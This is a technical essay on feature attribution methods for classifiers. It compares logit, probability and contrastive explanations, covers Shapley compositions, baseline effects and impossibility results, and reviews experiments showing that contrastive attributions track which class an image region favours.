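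Recent work on path methods still explains the probability. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) does so by default, and reports that switching to the logit lowered the maps' scores on DiffID, a quality measure, in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.129 on average. The paper attributes this to saturated logits with tiny or unstable gradients. That seems doubtful as a general explanation, because the softmax is what saturates; in a linear model the logit's gradient is the same everywhere. A simpler possible explanation is that the logit leaves out the other classes. What a quality measure tracks also matters, and Srinivas and Fleuret advise that tests which delete pixels should track the probability or the accuracy, not the logit. The paper compares the probability only with a single logit, not with the score gap.

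### Shapley compositions

Weighted contrast is limited because a contrast compresses a feature's effect on all the classes into one number. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) keeps the whole effect by giving each feature a list of positive numbers, one per class, that sum to 1. This list is called a Shapley composition.

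Adding such lists in the ordinary way would produce totals other than 1, so Noé and colleagues use operations that the statistician John Aitchison devised for proportions. "Adding" two lists means multiplying them class by class and rescaling the result to sum to 1. "Multiplying" a list by a number means raising each entry to that power and rescaling in the same way. A Shapley composition is the usual Shapley average computed with these operations. They prove that it is the only quantity in this setting with the Shapley properties of linearity, completeness, and equal treatment of features that have equal effects.

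They measure contributions relative to the average prediction over the data. If we use the example's zero baseline instead, each composition is the softmax of the feature's row in the table.

| | A | B | C | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.375 | 0.618 | 0.007 | 3.49 |
| Feature 2 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| Feature 3 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.82 |

Multiplying the three rows class by class and rescaling gives the classifier's output of 0.816, 0.182 and 0.002. The logarithm of the ratio between two entries in a feature's row is that feature's contribution to the score gap between those two classes. For feature 1, the contribution to the gap between A and B is $\log(0.375/0.618)$, or −0.5, and the same calculation for A and C gives +4. Adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't change the output, because the rescaling cancels it.

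The length in the last column measures how far a feature moves the whole set of probabilities. It is computed by summing the squared gap contributions over all pairs of classes, dividing by the number of classes, and taking the square root. Feature 1 has by far the greatest length, mainly because it moves A and B away from C. A ranking by length therefore puts feature 1 first, as A's own attribution does, but explaining why A beat B still requires looking at the ratio between A's and B's entries.

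Noé and colleagues apply the method to a classifier that sorts iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. For one flower of the species versicolor, the features' contributions have lengths of 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length. The contribution of petal length has almost no component for or against virginica, so it must act almost entirely on the choice between versicolor and setosa. Someone with a separate Shapley chart for each species would have to work this out by comparing the charts. Noé and colleagues also object to separate charts because adding up one feature at a time can produce intermediate values that don't sum to 1 and so aren't probabilities.

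Compositions make the explanation more complicated. Those for up to four classes fit in a single picture in two or three dimensions, but with more classes the user has to choose which groups to compare, or read bar charts with one bar per class. With many features, compositions are also as hard to compute as ordinary Shapley values, and the algorithm that Noé and colleagues use to estimate them assumes that the features are independent. They demonstrate the method on four flower measurements and on handwritten digits, which they reduce to six features in the four-class case, so it is unclear how well it would work on an image like the albatross photograph, with its thousands of pixels and 200 possible species.

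## What the sign and size of a contribution can mean

After choosing the right score to explain, such as the winner's gap over the runner-up, one still has to decide what a contribution of +4 to that score means. A feature can have a positive contribution even if increasing it would not raise the score, and this can happen even in a linear model. A feature with a contribution of zero can still affect the score, and one with a large contribution may not matter much.

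### Positive contributions on a falling slope

Shapley values require a rule for absent features. The most common one, which *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) writes out, keeps the known features at their actual values and averages the score over the data for the rest. If the score is a weighted sum, adding a feature replaces its average value $\bar{x}_i$ with its actual value $x_i$, whichever other features are present. The gain is the same in every order, so the Shapley value is

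$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i).$$

Suppose a bank's model has a weight of −2 for each missed payment. An applicant has missed one payment, and the average applicant has missed three, so her missed payments contribute −2 × (1 − 3) = +4 to her score. The +4 is how much higher her score is than it would be with an average payment record. Each further missed payment would still lower her score by 2, so the plus sign does not mean that missing more payments would help her.

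A nonlinear function can produce the same mismatch when the input lies above the baseline. Suppose a score depends on one feature and equals 0, 3 and 2 when the feature is 0, 1 and 2, with straight lines between those points and beyond. For an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the average slope along the path is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so Integrated Gradients gives 2 × 1 = +2. This matches the 2-point drop in the score from lowering the feature all the way to 0. But the slope at the input is −1, so lowering the feature a little would raise the score, despite the positive contribution.

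### The scale of the output

The sign can also depend on whether the method explains the logit or the probability. Take a two-class classifier with a single output, whose logit is already the gap between the classes. It has two features and a single baseline input, with these outputs:

| Features present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5000 |
| Feature 1 | −1 | 0.2689 |
| Feature 2 | 5 | 0.9933 |
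| Both | 7 | 0.9991 |

Feature 1 changes the logit by −1 when it comes first and by +2 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, +0.5. On the probability scale, the same two changes are −0.2311 and +0.0058, which average about −0.113. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the top, so it shrinks the logit gain of 2 far more than the logit loss of 1.

Both numbers are correct Shapley values. If the user wants to know what would happen without feature 1, the logit version has the right sign, since removing the feature lowers the logit from 7 to 5 and the probability from 0.9991 to 0.9933. Neither version has the right size. The logit version's +0.5 is a quarter of the 2 points the logit would lose, because half of the average comes from the case where feature 2 is absent, although it is present in the real input.

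Such a reversal requires a feature that raises the logit in some combinations and lowers it in others. With a single baseline, a feature that raises the logit in every combination also raises the probability in each, so its contribution has the same sign on both scales. The contribution's size relative to those of other features can still change a great deal.

### Baselines and shifted inputs

Even in the linear model, a contribution can correctly be positive for one baseline and negative for another. The one missed payment contributes +4 when the baseline is the average applicant, but −2 × (1 − 0) = −2 when the baseline is an applicant who has never missed a payment.

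Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed how easily a baseline can change its meaning unnoticed. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. To compensate, they adjusted the constant term of each unit in the first layer. If a unit computes $w \cdot x + b$ and every input moves by $m$, replacing $b$ with $b - w \cdot m$ leaves the result unchanged:

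$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks had the same weights, gradients and output for every digit, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%. Their plain gradient maps were therefore identical, but gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros each produced different heatmaps for the two networks.

Integrated Gradients produces different heatmaps because a baseline of zeros is a black image in the first encoding and a white image in the second. Suppose both networks are linear and give one pixel a weight of 2. If the pixel is white, it contributes 2 in the first network and 0 in the second. If it is black, it contributes 0 in the first and −2 in the second. When Kindermans and colleagues defined the baseline as the darkest value in the data, the baseline shifted with the encoding and the heatmaps matched again.

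That repair doesn't work for every shift. When they added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant, the checkerboard showed up in the Integrated Gradients maps with either baseline, because an image filled with the darkest value no longer corresponds to a black image in the original encoding. They also used a drawing of a cat to design a shift that would control what gradient times input showed for a particular digit.

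Kindermans and colleagues treat these results as failures of the methods, and propose that an attribution should not change when a shift of the inputs leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. For Integrated Gradients, the problem seems to be the choice of baseline. Applying the same shift to the baseline, including the checkerboard, would reproduce the original contributions exactly, but a user can only do this if they know how the data was preprocessed. Kindermans and colleagues note that a bad baseline is harder to spot with sound or text, where looking at the heatmap helps little.

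Subtracting one class's contributions from another's doesn't remove the problem. A shift common to all the logits cancels, but moving the inputs by $m$ still changes each feature's gradient-times-input contribution to the gap between the two logits. The change is $m_i$ times the gradient of the gap with respect to that feature.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of methods and models, no rule for reading contributions is guaranteed to avoid these mismatches.

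The theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness, but the baseline can now be a probability distribution over inputs. In that case, the contributions add up to the input's score minus the average score, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, over inputs $X$ drawn from that distribution.

The second, which they also call linearity, is narrower than the linearity defined earlier. It concerns only models without interactions, where the score is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. In such a model, feature $j$ must receive the contribution it would receive if $f_j$ were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, given a mild smoothness condition for Integrated Gradients. Together, the two properties leave no freedom at all in a model without interactions:

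$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

So the contribution depends on the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline. The slope at the input doesn't appear.

Bilodeau and colleagues then set up the user's problem as a statistical test. The user wants to know how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value and the other features stay put. There are two candidate behaviours, for instance "rising" and "falling". The user looks at the contributions and applies some rule, possibly with a random element, to decide whether to reject "rising" in favour of "falling". Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

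- Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps "rising" when it is true, for whichever rising model makes this probability lowest.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects "rising" when "falling" is true, again for the least favourable model.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both. Always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Any rule that ignores the model has a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1, and the theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

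$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. A baseline of zeros normally lies outside that range, and a baseline drawn from the training data needs only one example outside it. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either of the candidate ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy this because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

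The proof builds two models with the same contributions, one rising near the input and the other falling. Each model can have any behaviour near the input, with a straight piece attached outside that range. Changing the slope of that piece changes the function's average over the baseline but not its behaviour near the input, so the slope can be set to make the contribution equal any chosen number. The proof uses the same number for both models, so the rule must reject "rising" with the same probability for both.

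The one-feature curve is a small example of this. All four functions below consist of straight lines, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0.

| Score at 0, 1 and 2 | Slope at the input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 2 | −1 | +2 |
| 0, 1, 2 | +1 | +2 |
| 5, 3, 2 | −1 | −3 |
| 2, 3, 2 | −1 | 0 |

The first two functions have the same contribution and opposite slopes. The first and third are identical between 1 and 2, yet their contributions have opposite signs. The fourth has a contribution of zero although the score changes as soon as the feature moves. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone couldn't support this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

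The theorem's limitation also applies to a contrast between two classes. The theorem covers rules that use the contributions to every output, including one that subtracts the runner-up's contributions from the winner's.

Bilodeau and colleagues also try to show that the sign of the contribution often disagrees with the sign of the slope in a simple model drawn at random. They take scores of the form $ax^n - x$, draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and set the input to 1. They state that the signs disagree between 25% and 50% of the time for baselines whose average value of $X^n$ lies between 1/2 and 1. However, the proof drops a term and works only if the baseline also has a mean of zero. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline input of 0.9, which meets the stated condition, the signs disagree in only about 0.9% of cases. The result is correct for baselines with a mean of zero, and it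 again shows how much depends on the baseline.

### Eight datasets

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether the networks people actually train are close to the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this in 2022 on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained 10 networks on each dataset from different random starts. Average accuracy ranged from 80% on credit approval and CIFAR-10 to 100% on wine. On abalone, where the network predicts a number, the mean squared error was 4.5.

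They picked 20 test inputs per dataset and moved one feature at a time through 20 evenly spaced values, up to 10% of the feature's range in either direction. They used the results to determine whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, which matters to someone who wants to change a decision. They also determined whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varies more than it does in 80% of comparable cases. They then tried to predict the first answer from the contribution's signed value and the second from its absolute size, using 40 cut-offs for each.

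SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) were sometimes much better than guessing, but not reliably. On images, every method was near chance. Results were similar for movements of any size between 1% and 50% of the range.

These experiments are strong evidence against reading the direction of a feature's effect from the sign of its contribution, as Bilodeau and colleagues did and practitioners often do, but weaker evidence against the attributions themselves. In a linear model the Shapley value is $w(x - \bar{x})$, so for an input below the average its sign is the opposite of $w$'s. A test that ignores this would do badly even on a linear model, although dividing by $x - \bar{x}$ would recover $w$ exactly. The same sign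 flip may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros, which was the average of the rescaled data, than with a baseline of each feature's lowest value. No input lies below the lowest value, so with that baseline as $x'$, the multiplier $x - x'$ can't be negative.

The image results are hard to interpret for a different reason. Each feature was a single pixel, and each test used a sample of 10 pixels. Changing one pixel's value by a tenth of its range probably has very little effect on a classifier's output, and people who look at heatmaps generally look at regions.

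### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because the division above then gives the weight. It also compares the worst rising model with the worst falling model, and a user who knew something about what training tends to produce could rule out many of these models. Bilodeau and colleagues accept this, but say the experiments suggest that ordinary training doesn't supply enough structure by itself.

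The theorem does not apply to gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on the gradient can perfectly distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one for small enough changes. They also prove that complete and linear methods can fail at this task, because the contributions depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline, however small the neighbourhood is. For larger changes, the gradient has no such guarantee. At an input of 2 on the first curve, the slope is −1, so extrapolating from it predicts that lowering the feature to 0 would raise the score by 2. The score would actually fall by 2.

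The theorem also doesn't make the contributions false. In a model without interactions, $\phi_j$ is exactly the difference between the feature's effect at its actual value and its average effect over the baseline. That may be the right comparison for someone who asks why this bird photograph scored higher than a blank image. It partly explains why a class's score is high, and if the quantity being explained is the gap between two classes' scores, it can partly explain why one class beat the other. The theorem is about a separate question, which is what would happen if the input changed a little.

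For that question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. To find out whether a feature makes any difference, one can try $n$ random values within $\delta$ of the current one and see whether the output moves. Suppose that the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, and that the user wants to detect any effect of at least $\varepsilon$. This test raises no false alarms, and they give its probability of finding a real effect as

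$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five runs would find the effect with a probability of about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For 10 pixels, which a watermark on an X-ray might cover, the same limits require roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. That is feasible for testing one suspected watermark, but not for searching a whole image for unknown ones. The method also assumes that the user can say in advance which features and changes they care about.

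### Features that can't change the label

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether contributions predict how a score moves. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raise a separate objection about the label. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they argue that exact Shapley values can give a high rank to features that have no bearing on why an input received its label.

Their definition of "no bearing" comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a label if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the label, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature removes the guarantee. A feature is relevant to the label if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. The relevant features are also exactly those that appear in some minimal set whose change could alter the label, so the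 definition covers both keeping and losing the label.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives the example of a small decision tree with four on-off features. The tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is off and exactly one of features 2, 3 and 4 is on, and 0 otherwise. For an input with all four features off, the label is 0. Keeping features 2, 3 and 4 off guarantees this label whatever the value of feature 1. No other minimal set of features guarantees it, so features 2, 3 and 4 are relevant and feature 1 is irrelevant. Switching on any one of the relevant features alone changes the label to 1, while switching on feature 1 alone leaves it at 0.

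To compute Shapley values, they fix the known features and average the output over all combinations of values for the others, with equal weight. The calculation for feature 1 is as follows.

| Other features known | Average without feature 1 | Average with feature 1 | Change | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 | 1/4 |
| Any one | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/4 |
| Any two | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/4 |
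| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted sum is 11/64, or about 0.172. Features 2, 3 and 4 each get about −0.120, so feature 1, the irrelevant one, has the largest Shapley value of the four. Only the last row of the table describes the actual input, with the other three features off, and feature 1 changes nothing in that row. Its whole score comes from the other three rows, where at least one of the other features is unknown.

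The obvious reply is that feature 1's attribution has a different sign from those of features 2, 3 and 4. The attributions explain the score for label 1, so feature 1's positive number means that it pushes towards 1, against the label the tree chose. Someone who looked only for evidence in favour of label 0 would correctly find features 2, 3 and 4. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that feature 1 plays no part in changing the label to 1 either, so it shouldn't count as evidence for 1. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on-off features and found that in 11.65% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign for at least one input.

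They also found that in 61.72% of the functions, some irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on at least one of the function's 16 inputs. In 11.90%, a relevant feature scored exactly zero on at least one input. Across all combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at most about 10%. An irrelevant feature came first outright, as in the decision tree above, in 1.90% of the functions but in only 1,664 of the 1,048,544 combinations, or 0.16%.

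In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a function and an input for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature first. Their bounds on how many functions have the various problems are loose, and they leave the question of how common these functions are to future work. They disclose that NeurIPS rejected the paper in 2023. *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

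None of these examples violates the axioms behind Shapley values. The axioms guarantee a score of zero only for a feature that never changes the average output, whichever other features are known. Feature 1 does change it, since knowing that it is off doubles the share of inputs with label 1 from 3/16 to 3/8. That is a possibly useful fact about the classifier in general, but it doesn't help explain why this input received a 0. The mistake is to treat a feature's average effect over many partly unknown inputs as its role in one known decision.

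Relevance also has drawbacks as a standard. It requires a guarantee over every possible combination of values, including ones that would never occur in real data. It is also a yes-or-no property, so it can't rank the relevant features. In a photograph with thousands of pixels, nearly every pixel probably belongs to some minimal sufficient set, in which case a list of relevant features would explain very little.

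### Corrected value functions

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that a repaired Shapley value, one that is always zero for irrelevant features and never zero for relevant ones, would be practical. Computing it would reveal which features are relevant, and deciding relevance is NP-complete for a large family of logical circuits, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. Ordinary Shapley values for the same circuits are quick to compute, so a repaired version would either not exist or take much longer to compute.

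*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the flaws in SHAP scores to the value function, the rule that assigns a number to each set of known features, and not to the Shapley formula itself. It proposes other value functions, which are at least as hard to compute as the usual one, and simple changes to the SHAP software that achieve some of the desired properties. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) also attributes the flaws solely to the value function, and replaces it with one of the kind used in classical game theory.

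One such value function assigns 1 to a set of features if the set is sufficient for the label and 0 if it is not. In the decision tree, only the set of features 2, 3 and 4 and the set of all four features get a 1. Adding feature 1 never raises a set's value, so its Shapley value is 0. The other three features are all needed and play identical roles, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The ranking of the features now agrees with their relevance.

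*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out what a corrected value function should satisfy. A feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The scores should not depend on which numbers stand for the classes, and the method should work even when the classes have no numerical order. Averaging the output can't meet the last requirement, because it treats class labels as quantities. A value function based on sufficiency depends only on whether the label stays the same, so it doesn't change when the same function is added to every logit, or when logits are converted to probabilities, as in the example where +0.5 became −0.113.

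However, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proves that two of its value functions never produce a negative score and that a third never produces a positive one. With any of these, all the features that matter get scores with the same sign, so the scores can't show that some features supported the label while others opposed it. In the three-feature linear example, feature 1 raised A's logit by 5 but reduced A's lead over B by 0.5, and a score that is never negative can't represent that reduction.

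Scores based on sufficiency also don't explain why A beat B in particular, because a set of features guarantees the label A only if it keeps every other class from winning. One could instead give a set the value 1 whenever it guarantees that A scores higher than B, ignoring the other classes. That would make B the foil, but the scores would still have only one sign, and computing them would still require checking the guarantee over every combination of values for the remaining features. Huang and Marques-Silva consider a full table of outputs realistic for at most 30 to 40 on-off features, and a small photograph has thousands of pixels.

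## Experiments comparing single-class and contrastive attributions

In the three-feature example, the feature with the largest positive attribution for the winning class helped the runner-up even more. Since 2018, several groups have tested whether this happens in trained networks by computing per-class and contrastive attributions for the same inputs and comparing what each gets right.

### Maps that hardly change with the class

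In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) ran LRP on three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they drew one map for each of the network's top three classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top 100. The four maps were almost identical. When a photograph contained both a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "elephant" each highlighted both animals.

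Gu and colleagues explain the maps' similarity by the parts of the network that all classes share. A ReLU unit that is off for a given photograph passes nothing back, and a max-pooling layer passes everything back to one position, whichever class the calculation starts from. Their version of LRP also ignored negative weights in most layers, which probably made the maps more alike than the basic rule would have.

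To fix this, they made a second map for everything except the target class, starting from the same total score, then subtracted it from the first and set negative values to zero. The "zebra" map now highlighted only zebras. To test the maps, they covered a 9-by-9 patch around each map's brightest pixel and measured how far the correct class's output activation fell. On AlexNet, an older image network, the average drop was 0.162 with ordinary LRP and 0.209 with the contrastive version. On the deeper VGG16, it was 0.371 and 0.384. But Guided Backpropagation, a non-contrastive gradient method, reached 0.448 on VGG16, so contrast isn't necessary for finding a patch that matters to one class's score.

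Language models have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since a model that predicts the next word is in effect a classifier with a class for every word in its vocabulary. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of a model that predicts "barking". Gradient times input usually assigns the most importance to the word just before the prediction. Asking why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", or instead of "walking", gives more specific answers. Yin and Neubig also set out to test whether such answers help people simulate the model's behaviour.

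Jacovi and colleagues measured how much the evidence depends on the foil. They start from the vector $h$ that feeds the final layer and keep only its component along $w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}$, the one direction that separates the two classes' logits. They then remove a word or a concept from the input and record the change in

$$\frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}} + p_{\text{foil}}},$$

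which ignores all the other classes.

One classifier in these experiments reads a short biography and picks one of 27 professions. When it predicted "paralegal", masking the names and pronouns lowered that class's share by an average of 10.5 percentage points with "attorney" as the foil, 1.2 points with "accountant", and 0.02 points with "composer". About 90% of the paralegals in the data are women, so the classifier apparently used gender to tell paralegals from attorneys but hardly used it to tell them from composers. A single score for how much names and pronouns support "paralegal" could not show this difference between foils.

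A second classifier decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about whether the first sentence contained all the content words of the second. This changed the share of "entailment" by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral" and by 0.006 when it was "contradiction".

They also found some support for per-class explanations. In a few examples that the classifier got wrong, the most important word without a foil was usually also the most important word against one particular foil, most often the correct label. A per-class explanation can therefore happen to answer a contrastive question, but the user cannot tell which one. In one of the examples, the most important word without a foil differed from the most important word against the correct label.

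### Raising the score or raising the probability

Wang and Wang made the first of their two main comparisons on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with nine common image networks. They nudged every pixel up or down according to the sign of its attribution for a target class. With $N$ steps and a limit $\epsilon$ on the total change to any pixel, each step is

$$x^{(n+1)} = \text{clip}\left(x^{(n)} + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\text{sign}\,\phi(x^{(n)})\right),$$

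where the clip function keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and inside the range from 0 to 1. They took 1, 2 or 10 steps, using the gradient of the target's logit or its max, mean or weighted contrast.

The three-feature example suggests that following the weighted contrast should raise the winning class's probability more than following the gradient of its logit. Suppose each feature has the value 1 and can move by 0.1. All of A's weights are positive, so following the gradient of A's logit means raising all three features. A's logit rises from 7 to 7.7, but B's rises too, so A's lead grows only from 1.5 to 1.65. Following the weighted contrast means lowering feature 1 and raising the other two. A's logit then falls to 6.7, but its lead grows to 1.75. A's probability rises from 0.816 to 0.838 with the gradient and to 0.850 with the weighted contrast.

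The nine networks behaved similarly. Accuracy changed along with the target's probability but not with its logit. Wang and Wang report that weighted contrast raised probability and accuracy more than the other three attributions did in every setting.

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 after making two corrections. The printed formula took the smaller of $x - \epsilon$ and 0 as the lower limit for a pixel and the larger of $x + \epsilon$ and 1 as the upper limit, so it never held a pixel close to its original value. The original paper also gave $\epsilon$ as 0.001, but Wang and Wang told them that the experiments had used 0.003. With both corrections, they found the same pattern. The weighted and max contrasts raised the probability and the accuracy, and the plain gradient and mean contrast raised the logit. It makes sense that mean contrast behaves like the plain gradient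 here, because it differs little from a per-class attribution when there are many classes.

### Keeping only the highlighted regions

Wang and Wang's second comparison uses larger changes to the image. They took five datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart: 200 species of birds (CUB-200), 100 types of aircraft, 101 dishes, 102 flowers and 196 models of car. For each image, they made Grad-CAM maps for the winning class and the runner-up, with and without weighted contrast. They kept only the regions with positive values, or only those with negative values, and blurred the rest.

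The experiments measure the relative probability of the two classes, which is $e^{f_1}/(e^{f_1} + e^{f_2})$ for the winner and one minus that for the runner-up. It depends only on the gap between their scores. Wang and Wang included only images where the runner-up's ordinary probability was above 0.1, so all the decisions were fairly close. The table gives the runner-up's average relative probability. "Supporting" regions have positive values in the runner-up's map, and "opposing" regions have negative values.

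| | Original image | Supporting regions kept, per-class map | Supporting regions kept, weighted contrast | Opposing regions kept, per-class map | Opposing regions kept, weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
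| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |
| Birds, repeated by Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The signs of weighted contrast attributions match the regions' effects on the classifier. Keeping the regions that favour the runner-up makes it the more likely of the two classes on average, and keeping the regions that count against it makes it much less likely than before.

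The per-class maps do badly, especially on birds. Keeping the regions that supposedly support the runner-up raised its relative probability from 0.290 to 0.406, and keeping the regions that supposedly oppose it raised it slightly more, to 0.418. Blurring alone could explain both increases, because it destroys evidence, and with no evidence left the average for either class should drift towards 0.5. On this measure, the sign of a per-class contribution carried practically no information about which of two bird species a region favoured. On the other four datasets, keeping the supporting regions raised the runner-up's relative probability above 0.5, which blurring alone wouldn't explain, so the signs carried some information there. But in all five datasets, keeping the opposing regions raised the relative probability when it should have lowered it.

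Wang and Wang got similar numbers whether they replaced the unwanted regions with zeros or with the average colour. A variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations by gradients at each position also gave similar numbers. They report the winner's results too, but these add less than they seem to, because when two classes hold nearly all the probability, the weighted contrast for one is close to the negative of that for the other. For example, keeping the regions that oppose the winning bird species left the runner-up with 0.752, but this is almost the same experiment as the one that gave 0.776.

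In the albatross photograph, blurring the regions that Grad-CAM marked as evidence against "black-footed albatross" lowered that class's probability from 0.221 to below 0.05, when it should have raised it. Blurring the regions that the weighted contrast marked as evidence against the class raised its probability to 0.835. Eriksson and colleagues mention that the photograph is mislabeled in Wang and Wang's paper, so "northern fulmar" may not have been a mistake. That doesn't affect the comparison, which is about how blurring changes the network's output.

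### What the reproduction changed

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring experiment on only the birds, with their own trained copy of VGG16. To make the comparison fairer, they blurred the same number of pixels for both maps, since a map with larger positive areas would otherwise leave more of the image intact. The gap between the two kinds of map remained. They then tried XGrad-CAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, and found a similar gap. The runner-up rose from 0.288 to 0.504 with the per-class map and to 0.785 with the contrastive one.

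Eriksson and colleagues matched Wang and Wang's numbers but could not reproduce their heatmaps. Wang and Wang reported that ordinary Grad-CAM maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones. In the reproduction, the negative areas were much larger in every image shown. Eriksson and colleagues couldn't find out why, because Wang and Wang don't explain how they drew their maps. Someone who judges these methods by eye could come away with quite different impressions from the two papers.

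They also looked at the images that Wang and Wang had left out, where the runner-up's probability was below 0.1. The winner's relative probability averaged 0.985 at the start. Keeping its supporting regions left it at 0.981 with the per-class map and 0.979 with weighted contrast, while keeping its opposing regions lowered it to 0.442 and 0.351, respectively. The first two results are weak evidence that the methods perform alike, because a class that starts at 0.985 has almost no room to rise. But the maps also looked the same to Eriksson and colleagues in these cases. They suggest that this is because the many weak rivals partly cancel each other out in the weighted sum, and because a dominant class tends to have attributions three or four times as strong as the others. So for a confident prediction, the winning class's own map may be about as informative as a weighted contrast, except when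 the user has a particular foil in mind. For instance, if the network gives a wrong class a high probability, the user will want to compare that class with the correct one, however low the correct one scored.

The experiments so far used convolutional networks, whose activations preserve the spatial layout of the image. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and mix information among all of them, so a late activation need not correspond to the part of the image at its position. Eriksson and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the food dataset and found that most Grad-CAM maps, contrastive or not, were nonsense. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which traces the flow of information between patches back through the layers, worked better. On a plate with both pad thai and rice, it highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and contrast sharpened the result.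 When one class dominated the picture, contrast again made little difference. These are a few chosen pictures with no measurements, so they show that contrastive maps are possible for transformers but not how good they are.

### Scoring a method on the output it explains

Eriksson and colleagues object that Wang and Wang measure all their results by class probability. Weighted contrast in effect explains that probability, so it seems obvious that it will beat a method that explains the logit on that measure.

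The objection is nearly decisive against the pixel-nudging test. If every pixel can move by the same small amount, moving each one in the direction of its gradient is the best way to raise the quantity whose gradient was taken. The gradient of the probability must therefore raise the probability most, and the gradient of the logit must raise the logit most, at least for small enough steps. The test does show how much the two quantities differ in real networks. The two gradients would have raised accuracy about equally if most of what raised one class's logit didn't also raise its rivals' logits.

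The blurring test is better evidence because contrastive maps could have failed it. The algebra doesn't guarantee that a gradient taken at the original image will predict the effect of blurring half of it, and the linear example showed that a weighted contrast can be misleading about large changes. The measure also depends only on the score gap, so it suits the question of why the network preferred one species to another.

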